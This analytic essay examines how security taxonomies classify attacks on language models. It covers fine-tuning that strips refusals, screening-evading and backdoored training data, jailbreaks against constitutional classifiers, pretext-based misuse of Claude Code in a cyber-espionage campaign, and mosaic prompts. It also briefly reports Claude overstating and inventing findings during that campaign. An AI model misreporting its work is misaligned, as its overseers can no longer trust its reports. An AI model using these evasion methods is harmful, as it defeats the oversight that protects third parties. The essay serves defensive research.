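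The reply is plausible. If weak optimisation is the explanation, white-box attacks should overtake chat-only attacks as search methods improve. Testing this would require giving the same attackers, human or automated, the same number of turns, attempts and hours, once with only the model's text and once with its weights as well. Researchers would need to repeat the test as methods improve, because a single result would show only what attackers could do with the weights at the time. If attackers with the best available methods still gained nothing from the weights, the white-box label would be of little use in judging how dangerous a jailbreak is, although an attacker who has the weights can also change them.

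The human lead over automated search could disappear sooner. Nasr and colleagues expect their search program would do considerably better with several independent runs, because its results varied a lot from run to run. The program also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose new attacks, and more capable models have since appeared. A fair comparison would give the program as many independent attempts at each scenario as there were people in the competition.

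## Attackers who can retrain the model

NIST calls the ability to modify a model's parameters "model control". Attackers can get it by downloading an open-weight model or by using a commercial fine-tuning service. They can then fine-tune the model to remove the refusals it learned in safety training, or other built-in safety measures. NIST calls this attack "fine-tuning circumvention".

Someone who downloads a model has more control over it than a customer of a fine-tuning service, because they can set any weight to any value. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains a private copy of its model on them. The customer can send prompts to that copy but never sees its weights. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested OpenAI's service for *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), the only setting they could choose was the number of passes through the data. The customer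 arguably has what NIST calls training data control, even though NIST counts fine-tuning services as a source of model control.

Model control also makes model poisoning possible, in which someone supplies a corrupted model for others to use. Fine-tuning circumvention could involve an identical training run, but the attacker alters a copy for personal use, so no victim relies on it. If the attacker later publishes that copy and describes it honestly, people who download it get what they wanted. They become victims if it also contains a hidden backdoor.

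### Is it a causative attack?

The definition of a causative attack, read literally, covers fine-tuning circumvention, because the fine-tuner chooses all the data for the last stage of training. The order of moves in a fine-tuning service also matches the causative game. The provider chooses the learning procedure H, the customer chooses the examples X, H produces a new model f, and the customer chooses the prompts E. The cost C(x, f(x), y) could be 1 whenever f answers a request x whose correct response y is a refusal.

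The causative label is misleading, though, because in the Berkeley examples the defender keeps using f after the attack. The owner of a poisoned spam filter loses mail because the filter still sorts it. When an attacker retrains a model to remove its refusals, only the attacker uses that copy, and everyone else's works as before. Other people may be harmed, for instance if the model helps the attacker commit fraud, but not because they depended on a model that the attack broke.

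Barreno and colleagues assumed a defender of that kind when they doubted that a learner could learn anything useful to the defender from data the attacker fully controlled. They did allow that some strategies could make such an attacker's task harder. For example, a defender could run several classifiers and give more weight to those with better records, so that over many rounds the combined system does almost as well as the best of them. This only works if the defender keeps running the system and finds out which answers were right. An attacker who fine-tunes the model also controls all the data in the last stage of training, but wants the model to learn from it as well as possible.

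The gap also shows in a footnote by Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, which argues that research on attacks against language models is making little progress. They note that fine-tuning would be a trivial attack on an image classifier, since the attacker could train it to be inaccurate. The attack also achieves nothing if the classifier is the attacker's own copy. For example, ruining a downloaded spam filter does not help a spammer get messages past anyone else's filter.

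### Why the altered copy is worth having

A spammer only wants to get messages past a filter, but someone attacking a language model may want to use its knowledge and skills. The model gets most of these from pre-training, while safety training mainly teaches it when to refuse. If fine-tuning removes the refusals but preserves the knowledge and skills, the attacker has a capable assistant that no longer refuses requests.

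There is some evidence that safety training leaves those capabilities largely intact. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them, and a little more fine-tuning can bring a hidden capability back.

Researchers differ on how much of a model's ability an attacker must preserve. Rando and colleagues say that attackers need not maintain general capabilities as long as they can get the harmful information they want. In *TamperBench* (2026), a set of standard tests for altered models, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model keeps most of its general ability. Without that condition, their search found models that seemed harmful because they had stopped refusing requests, but might have been too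 damaged to give practical help. These positions are compatible, because an attacker who wants one piece of information can tolerate a model that has become bad at arithmetic but still needs that information to be correct.

### Ten examples for twenty cents

Qi and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in 2023. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's service, and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat, both of which already had safety training. Before and after fine-tuning, they sent each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that the companies' policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that received the worst score. Alpaca and Dolly are widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers.

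| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates vary because the tests used different system prompts. The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. The ten-example attack on Llama adjusted the weights only five times, although Meta had put great effort into the model's safety training. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training at the time changed models fairly superficially.

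Both models are now obsolete, and GPT-4's scores measured whether an answer broke the rules, not whether it would have helped a criminal. The results for harmless data still matter for classification because they involve no attacker. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may partly forget its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful may work against its refusals. They imagine a company that fine-tunes an educational chatbot for high school students without noticing that its safeguards have weakened. Here people do rely on the altered model, but nobody meant to harm them. The same is true of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example can make a model misbehave much more widely.

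### What the provider of a service can check

Qi and colleagues tried three measures that a company selling fine-tuning can take: inspecting the customer's data before training, adding its own data during training, and testing the model afterwards.

Qi and colleagues ran their 100 harmful examples through three existing moderation tools, which flagged between 4% and 17% of the requests and between 17% and 27% of the answers. OpenAI's own screening of fine-tuning data flagged none of the examples. GPT-4, acting as a judge, gave all 100 the worst score, so a better screen was possible. But Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples that contained nothing harmful and trained the model to put obedience first. Neither the tools nor GPT-4 flagged these. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on them for ten passes, its harmful-answer rate rose from 0% to 87.3%.

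Adding safety data made both attacks much less effective. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 refusals with the 100 harmful examples, the harmful-answer rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding ten refusals to the ten obedience examples lowered it from 87.3% to 13.0%. Both rates were still well above the original model's.

Testing the finished model can fail if the attacker expects it. Qi and colleagues planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, and the resulting model gave harmful answers to 4.2% of ordinary test requests but 63.3% of requests that contained the trigger. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would have seen a model only slightly worse than the original.

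These figures are no guide to what providers catch today. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about the attacks before publishing, and said the company might change its safeguards as a result. But harmful training is still difficult to screen out. In 2026 Hossain and colleagues listed ways to get it past a provider's checks, such as hiding a backdoor in the data or mixing a small share of harmful examples into harmless ones.

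A provider also has protections against an attacker whose training data passes its screening. The altered model still runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can filter prompts and answers, look for suspicious use and close the customer's account.

### Training a model to resist tampering

The developer of an open-weight model has none of these options after release. Hossain and colleagues group the defences by whether they are applied before release, during later fine-tuning or after that fine-tuning, and point out that the last two kinds require someone to control fine-tuning centrally. Researchers have therefore tried to make safety training harder to undo.

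One prominent method is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), by Tamirisa and colleagues (2025). It rehearses the attack during training:

1. The developer takes a copy of the current model and fine-tunes it as an attacker would.
2. The developer measures how far the attacked copy prefers harmful answers to refusals.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would leave a less harmful model.
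4. A separate penalty discourages changes that would make the model worse at ordinary tasks.

The developer repeats this many times, looking for weights θ that minimise

E[L(a(θ))] + λR(θ),

where a is a simulated attack, a(θ) is the model after that attack, L measures how harmful the attacked model is, R measures the loss of ordinary ability, and λ sets the balance between the two. The E is an average over the simulated attacks. This gives the moves in the right order for an open-weight model: the developer chooses the weights, then the attacker chooses how to retrain them. In the causative game, by contrast, the defender chooses the learning procedure that the attacker has to work with. TAR's weakness is that a real attacker need not use any of the attacks that the developer simulated.

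Another method, SEAM, by Wang and colleagues (2025), tries to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. Let g_h be the gradient of the model's error on harmful examples and g_b the gradient of its error on ordinary ones. Each gradient points in the direction in which that error rises fastest. An attacker lowers the first error by moving the weights a small distance against g_h, which changes the second error by about

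−η (g_b · g_h),

where η sets the size of the step. SEAM trains the model so that the two gradients point in opposite directions. Their product is then negative, the change is positive, and the model gets worse at ordinary tasks as it gets better at harmful ones. If this worked reliably, a language model would be like the spam filter above, and the attacker would only ruin a private copy.

Neither TAR nor SEAM has done well in independent tests. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, raised attack success against both from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%, without any fine-tuning. Both methods aim to stop an attacker from teaching a model harmful behaviour, which offers limited protection when the model already has the relevant knowledge.

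Hossain and colleagues ran a broader test on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences, including TAR. For each of nine attacks on each model, a program tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how far the answers comply and how specific and convincing they are. Every model, defended or not, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

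The search over settings partly explains why these results differ from those that developers of defences had reported. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, papers on defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best resisted several hundred steps. Rando and colleagues see this as a problem of evaluation as well as design. An attacker who can alter the weights as well as the prompt has many more settings to try, so a defence can look strong because its testers chose poor attack settings.

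### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

An attacker cannot retrain a model to reveal something it never learned, unless the attacker can teach it that information. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on unfiltered text and some on text from which they had removed documents about potentially dangerous biology.

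The strictest filter that O'Brien and colleagues used removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pre-training. A milder version sent some flagged documents to a small classifier, which could keep harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

They measured the missing knowledge with fairly harmless biology questions that serve as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge. The original multiple-choice test was easy to game because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a version in which the model did not see the choices side by side.

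The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. O'Brien and colleagues put this at more than ten times the resistance of the earlier defences they compared. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to dangerous biology quickly broke those defences, but it did not change the filtered models' scores.

This looks like one of the Berkeley group's general strategies against causative attacks, removing malicious data from the training set, but here the developer removes data because of what someone may later do with the knowledge it contains. The documents that O'Brien and colleagues removed were mostly accurate, and no attacker had planted them. Learning from them would have improved the model's knowledge of biology, so they would not have met RONI's criterion for rejection, a drop in accuracy.

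The filtered models still used the answer without difficulty when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing it into the prompt, so a filtered model that can search the web may recover some of the knowledge it lacks. Adding circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, stopped the models from using such passages. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

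Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for removing a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests. Two other groups removed toxic or other harmful text from pre-training and found that their models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, so filtering out those documents removes the facts. A tendency to comply with harmful requests does not require such knowledge. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the finding by Qi and colleagues that ten examples with no harmful content could make a model comply with almost anything.

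O'Brien and colleagues say that resistance to 10,000 steps of retraining is not very large in absolute terms. Their own attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think good training data may be harder to get. The documents and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might need rarer expertise. That would stop some attackers, but probably not a well-funded group with its own specialists. It is too early to say how well filtering would protect a leading open-weight model, because the models tested were small and not competitive with others of their size, and a better attack might succeed.

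### Who can still defend

Attackers can also send a large number of prompts to a company's model, collect the replies, and train their own model to imitate them. This is called distillation, and many developers use it legitimately to make small models from large ones. Unlike in the other two cases, the original model never changes.

| | Paid fine-tuning service | Downloaded model | Model trained on another's outputs |
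|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the training examples | The customer, though the provider can reject or add some | The attacker | The attacker chooses the prompts, and the provider's model writes the answers |
| Who chooses the learning procedure | The provider | The attacker | The attacker |
| Who holds the resulting weights | The provider | The attacker | The attacker |
| When the original developer can act | Before, during and after training | Before release | While its model is answering |

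The service is closest to the causative game because a defender chooses H and keeps control of the result. The main difference is that the provider wants to restrict the model's user, while the owner of a spam filter wants to protect the filter's user.

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can filter the pre-training data, train the model to resist tampering, or decide not to publish. Once attackers have downloaded the model, the developer can't recall their copies, and releasing a safer version doesn't replace them. Anyone defending after that has to work outside the model, for instance by enforcing laws against fraud or protecting the computers that an attacker might target.

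In distillation, the attacker can only query the company's model, so the attack on that model is exploratory. The new model learns from data that the attacker collected, but nobody has corrupted its training. NIST's nearest category is model extraction, a privacy attack that obtains details of a model's architecture or parameters. It fits only partly, because an attacker can train a new model to imitate another's answers without learning the other model's architecture or parameters.

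The company can limit and monitor queries. It can also refuse harmful requests, which keeps those answers out of the imitating model's training data. But the attacker can leave the refusals out of that data too. Once the imitating model exists, the company has no more control over it than over a downloaded model.

A developer can use the same process defensively. O'Brien and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues (2025), who used distillation on filtered data to make small models (at most 500 million parameters) that lacked an unwanted capability, and tested them against up to 500 steps of harmful fine-tuning. The developer chooses which of the original model's abilities the new one learns, as the attacker does in the third case.

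## Getting forbidden content as the attacker's goal

Most people who want forbidden content from a language model send it a prompt rather than change its weights, and the model either answers or refuses. A language model is most like a spam filter when it makes this decision, so this is where the early taxonomy is most likely to fit jailbreaks.

### Refusal as a yes-or-no decision

We can treat the system as a binary classifier that labels a request positive by refusing it and negative by answering it. Answering a harmful request is then a false negative, which Barreno and colleagues would call an integrity violation. Refusing a harmless request is a false positive, which they would call an availability violation. They restricted their scheme to binary classifiers, and this reading fits because it ignores everything about the answer except whether there is one.

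A jailbreak now belongs in the same cell as "the shifty spammer", who rewrites an advertisement until the filter passes it. The exploratory game also fits jailbreaks. The developer chooses H, the user chooses the prompts, and C assigns the developer a large penalty for each false negative and a smaller one for each false positive. A developer who refuses more of the doubtful requests gets fewer false negatives and more false positives, like the owner of a strict spam filter.

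The resemblance is closest when a developer puts separate filters around the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

1. They write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry.
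2. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers of both kinds. Software then varies them by translating and paraphrasing them and by adding known jailbreak techniques.
3. The developers train two classifiers on the results. One reads the user's prompt. The other reads the answer while the model is writing it and can cut it off partway.
4. They try many combinations of thresholds and keep the one that catches the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed at most half a percentage point of extra refusals on a public collection of conversations.

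Step 4 is the Berkeley trade-off between the two kinds of error, with the false positives capped in advance.

### Thousands of hours of attacks

Sharma and colleagues were mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly every question in a field. Anthropic invited 405 people to look for one and offered up to $15,000 for each report. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). For each report, participants had to use one strategy to get answers to ten questions about weapons. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

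This prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable as a product. Anthropic then built a system to block information about chemical weapons that was more lenient and needed less computation, and tested it with automated attacks. With safety training alone, 86% of the jailbreak attempts succeeded. Adding the filters cut this to under 5%. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

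These good results come from two different systems. People attacked a filter that was too strict to use, while the usable one faced only automated attacks. Anthropic's later post, *next generation constitutional classifiers*, reports that a bug bounty on the first generation of filters found one universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues report none, so the post may refer to a different round of testing.

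### A filter that reads both sides

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses in the first design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request through harmless material so that the input filter missed it. They could also get the model to answer in code words, which looked harmless when a filter checked the answer without the prompt. Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the answer and the prompt together.

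The remedy changes the mapping. If neither the request x nor the answer a looks harmful alone, the label y has to describe the pair, so f(x) becomes f(x, a). A spammer writes everything the filter classifies, whereas someone attempting a jailbreak writes only x and has to get the model to write a suitable a.

Anthropic then reduced the computation the system needs. In the two-stage version, a small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activity and adds almost no computation. This version sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. In the table, a serious attack is one that got adequate answers to more than five of eight questions.

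| System | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Traffic refused | Added computing, relative to the first design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The saving in computing is large, but the improvement in security from the third row to the fourth is less certain because the counts are so small. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 serious attacks on average, so finding only one would not be surprising even if security had not improved. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort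 and automated tools.

The drop in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but that figure came from a different filter and a small sample. Their own version of the first design refused 0.073% of traffic. The two-stage system without the probe refused less than both that version and the final system.

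This history resembles the iterated version of the Berkeley game, in which each side adjusts after seeing the last round. For a filter around a model, the old scheme identifies the two errors and the trade-off between them, and it describes reasonably well how attackers and defenders have responded to each other.

### Harmless requests refused

Averages over all traffic understate how much false positives affect some users. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry-related questions. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A chemist may run into such a filter every week, even if someone who asks for recipes never notices it.

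Over-refusal looks like an availability violation, but it usually comes from the developer's choice of a strict threshold, not from an attacker. After the Aspell dictionary attack, SpamBayes misjudged about a third of legitimate mail. Anthropic's prototype refused a larger share of its traffic because Anthropic had tried to make it robust. The Berkeley cost function can record such errors, but the taxonomy has no cell for them because it classifies attacks.

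An attacker might also provoke refusals on purpose. Once a filter of this kind flags an answer, it blocks everything that follows. An attacker could plant text resembling weapons instructions in a document, hoping that the filter will cut off an assistant's reply when an innocent user asks for a summary. This would be an exploratory attack on availability that works by causing false positives, and Barreno and colleagues had trouble finding examples of such attacks. The refusal rates above are little help in estimating this risk because they come from ordinary traffic. The nearest case in NIST's taxonomy is injected text that falsely forbids a model to use one of its tools. The model then withholds a service because it follows the false rule, without any error by a filter.

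### What the filter guards

A spam filter protects an inbox, whereas a refusal keeps the model from giving users content that it can produce. A supporter of the older taxonomies might reply that the model's dangerous knowledge is the asset that the refusal protects.

That makes a jailbreak look more like a breach of privacy, but NIST's privacy category covers restricted or proprietary information, such as training data, model weights or a company's documents. The answer to a forbidden question may already be in a library. If someone owns that answer, they lose nothing when the model repeats it, and any harm comes later, if someone acts on it.

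As with a retrained model, the people harmed are not players in the game. Someone hurt by the user of a jailbroken model may have had no dealings with the developer. The owner of a spam filter can measure the harm by counting the unwanted messages in the inbox, but the developer of a language model has to estimate harm to strangers.

A rough expression for that cost is

C = h(p₁ − p₀),

where h is the size of the harm, p₁ is the chance that the user brings it about with the model's answer, and p₀ is the chance without it. If the answer is wrong, or if the user could have found it with an ordinary search, p₁ is close to p₀ and the cost is close to zero. The filter has made the same error in either case. A count of false negatives therefore measures how well the filter works but says much less about how much danger it prevents.

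The costs may not be additive either. The Berkeley game sums them over separate inputs, but someone attempting a long technical process needs most of the answers. Sharma and colleagues argue that a model gives a non-expert significant help only if it is reliable, assists with the vast majority of their questions and supplies specific detail. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six questions out of ten, so they assume a 60% chance of success at each step. For a process with ten independent steps that each require a detailed answer, the chance of getting them all would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They stress that this calculation is only illustrative. But if the harm depends on having nearly all the answers, most of it comes from the last few leaks, and a sum of separate costs can't represent that.

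Universal jailbreaks fit the specificity axis badly for a similar reason. They need the classifier to fail on nearly every input in a class, not just on one chosen input or on any input that gets through. A developer could treat a series of exchanges as a single input, but would then have to work out which exchanges belong together, and a user can split a request across several of them.

### When the answer is no good

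Jailbreaks can also make the answers they obtain worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Checking whether weapons instructions would work takes expertise, so they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They told some models not to discuss biology or mathematics, and trained others to refuse. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing refusals by rewording school arithmetic to seem dangerous, for example by asking for a number of bombs. Because the rewording could itself have confused the model, they also wrote a version about harmless oddities such as unicorns, and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form.

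They define the jailbreak tax as

T = (U₀ − U₁) / U₀,

where U₀ is the accuracy of the original model and U₁ is its accuracy on the questions that it answered because of the jailbreak. If a model normally gets 90% of the questions right and a jailbroken one gets 45% right, the tax is 50%. Outright refusals do not count towards U₁, so the tax measures the quality of the answers separately from how often the attack works.

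Nikolić and colleagues tested eight kinds of jailbreak and found that the jailbreak tax, or loss of accuracy, varied enormously, even between attacks with similar success rates. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, reduced accuracy only slightly. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, was among the most damaging. The largest loss on mathematics was 92%. The models had clearly kept the ability to answer well, since the least damaging attacks recovered nearly all of it.

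Cunningham and colleagues saw the same unevenness when they tested two attacks that evade filters on Claude Opus 4, using hard multiple-choice science questions. The model scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other, which is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. By the formula above, the taxes are roughly 34% and 56%.

A tax this high reduces p₁, but developers can't rely on it. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find new methods that degrade the model less, and many-shot jailbreaking shows that this is possible. Nikolić and colleagues also review earlier work with mixed results. Jailbreaks made models worse at general knowledge questions on one benchmark, but there was little loss on another, which tested a single jailbreak on tasks for agents. The tax also doesn't determine p₀. Nikolić and colleagues cite Kapoor and colleagues (2024), who note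 that it is often unclear whether someone could have got the same help elsewhere.

The older literature covered part of this, since Lowd and Meek's cost function included how much a disguise weakens an advertisement. But a spammer can reread the advertisement before sending it, while someone who asks a model for instructions because they lack the expertise may be unable to tell a ruined answer from a good one.

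### From abuse to misuse enablement

The 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy, published in January 2024, dealt with these attacks by adding a fourth attacker goal, abuse, to availability, integrity and privacy. An abuse violation occurs when an attacker "repurposes a GenAI system's intended use to achieve their own objectives", for example to promote hate speech or write malicious code. The taxonomy classified a jailbreak as a direct prompt injection carried out for abuse.

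The definition was too broad to separate abuse from the other goals. Almost anyone who attacks a system makes it serve their own objectives, including a stranger who gets an assistant to summarize a web page falsely. The 2023 edition listed false summaries under both integrity and abuse, so even a reader who knew exactly what the attacker had done could not tell which goal to classify it under.

In 2025 NIST replaced "abuse" with "misuse enablement" in its list of attacker goals. An attacker with this goal seeks to "deliberately circumvent technical restrictions imposed by the GenAI system's owner on its use". NIST gives restrictions meant to prevent harm to others as an example, but its definition does not require harm. Technical restrictions include safety training and the system prompt. NIST explains that the techniques for circumventing restrictions are often the same whatever the restrictions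 are for, so a taxonomy of attacks need not specify the kinds of misuse.

This definition is an improvement for a security team, because the team can establish that someone got past a restriction without first deciding how dangerous the answer was or whether it was already on the internet. The definition also groups jailbreaks with fine-tuning circumvention, which has the same aim but works by changing the weights. And it doesn't require anyone to claim that a jailbroken model has failed its user.

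The drawback is that the category does not distinguish attacks by severity. A customer who tricks a shop's assistant into writing a poem, against the shop's instructions, has the same goal in NIST's terms as someone who extracts instructions for a weapon. The category also excludes a person who gets those weapon instructions from a model with no restrictions, because there was nothing to circumvent. The older definition could have included that person.

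Suppose a filter mistakenly blocks a chemist's harmless question, and the chemist rewords it until it passes. In the binary scheme, the question's true label y was always 0, so the chemist has corrected a false positive. But NIST's definition, read literally, makes the chemist an attacker who deliberately got round a technical restriction. The definition depends on what the owner restricts, not on whether the question should have been blocked, so it works only as well as those restrictions do.

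### The same text with different victims

Suppose the forbidden text is a convincing message that asks a bank's customers to enter their passwords on a fake website. In one case, a user jailbreaks an assistant, obtains the message and emails it to strangers. In another, an attacker uses the same jailbreak technique in instructions hidden in a web page. When someone else asks the assistant to summarise the page, it shows them the message as if it were genuine.

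In the 2025 edition, the first case is misuse enablement. The second appears to be an integrity violation, because NIST lists jailbreaking among the techniques for attacking integrity through indirect prompt injection. But it also fits the definition of misuse enablement, because the stranger deliberately got round a restriction on what the model may write. NIST says that indirect injection can serve "at least" the goals of availability, integrity and privacy, which allows for misuse but does not confirm it. Both cases would count as abuse under the 2023 edition, since it gave phishing as an example of abuse through indirect injection.

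The binary scheme also treats both cases as false negatives. That is enough for a filter that recognises the message, since it can block the message without knowing who wanted it. Other defences depend on which case it is. Screening web pages for hidden instructions could stop the second attack but not the first. Closing the account that received the message would stop the attacker in the first case, but in the second it would lock out the person whose password the attacker was trying to steal.

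## When the attacker is an ordinary user

Many people with harmful aims never need a jailbreak to get around a refusal, because honest users make the same requests. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for a working demonstration of an attack on a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. GPT-5.5 refuses under its standard safeguards but writes the demonstration for a user whom OpenAI has approved for security work. That user needs it to check that a repair has worked, but a criminal could use it to break into sites that still have the flaw.

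### A label that is not in the text

Barreno and colleagues score a classifier f on pairs (x, y) of an input and its true label, so the same text can appear twice with different labels. But f receives only x, so it has to treat both users alike and will be wrong about one of them. Suppose that a fraction q of the people who send this text are malicious, that answering one of them costs c₁, and that refusing an honest user costs c₂. The lowest average cost per request that any classifier can achieve is then

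min(q c₁, (1 − q) c₂).

The first term is the loss from answering everyone, and the second is the loss from refusing everyone. More training can't reduce this loss while the classifier's only input is the text. If one sender in 10,000 is malicious, refusing everyone does less harm only if a harmful answer is more than 9,999 times as bad as a needless refusal. That could easily be true of instructions for a weapon that might kill thousands, but it is less clear for a software flaw that anyone can read about.

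Whether an email is spam also depends on more than its text, since one person may want a newsletter that another considers junk. But the recipient knows which it is and has good reason to label it honestly. When a request is dual-use, meaning that it serves harmful and harmless purposes equally well, only the sender knows its purpose, and a malicious sender has a reason to lie. Neither source of labels that Barreno and colleagues suggested helps here. Someone who sorts requests by hand can't see what the sender intends. Running the demonstration on a test machine would only confirm that it exploits the flaw, which both users want it to do.

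### A hundred attackers in a million requests

Developers can still look for signs of intent, such as the name of a company the user has no connection with. But when malicious requests are rare, even a good signal can flag mostly harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000,000 similar requests are malicious, a signal that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 95 malicious requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

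| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the flagged requests are malicious. An analyst who spent five minutes on each flagged request would need about 840 hours. For half the flagged requests to be malicious, the signal could flag only about one harmless request in 10,500. The final version of Anthropic's weapons filter refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or one request in 2,000. At that rate, the signal would flag about 500 harmless requests along with the 95 malicious ones, so 16% of the flagged requests would be malicious. Even this is optimistic, because the 0.05% rate comes from ordinary traffic, which mostly doesn't resemble malicious requests, while all of the million requests in the example do.

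### Posing as a security firm

A provider could ask users to explain why they want something, but the explanation is also text the user writes. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes hackers who took advantage of this. Anthropic detected them in mid-September 2025 and attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

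The operators told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. An honest tester could have given the same explanation and requested the same scans.

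The operators had already launched their campaign when their sustained activity, which peaked at several operations per second, led to their detection. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banning accounts as it found them.

Anthropic is the only source for most of this. Its report names no victims, doesn't set out the evidence for blaming a Chinese group, and gives no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other security teams could check against their own records. Anthropic also urges those teams to use AI, which it sells, for defence. The claims about how independently Claude worked therefore deserve some caution, particularly since Anthropic admits that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work. The claim that matters most here, that a false job description helped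 to get Claude to attack real organisations, is easier to believe because Anthropic had little to gain from admitting it.

### Harmful tasks in harmless parts

Two years before Anthropic's disclosure, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, had argued that a filter which judges one output at a time can't guarantee safety. They called the attack a "mosaic prompt". The argument relies on four premises:

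1. A harmful output can consist of parts that are harmless on their own.
2. The model has to supply such parts to be useful for ordinary work.
3. A user can ask for each part in a separate conversation, so the filter never sees them together.
4. The user knows which parts to ask for and how to combine them.

Even if a filter allowed only two different outputs, a user could tell the model to treat one as 0 and the other as 1, and then read out a forbidden answer one binary digit at a time. This would require a model that follows such instructions perfectly and a filter that lets the instructions through. Glukhov and colleagues thought the models of 2023 would struggle with it.

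The fourth premise is the weakest. A user can get the letters of the alphabet from a model and arrange them into a forbidden text only if they already know the text, so the model has contributed nothing. Glukhov and colleagues accept this and say the practical risk must be judged case by case. Their argument therefore rules out a guarantee but doesn't show how much an attacker would gain.

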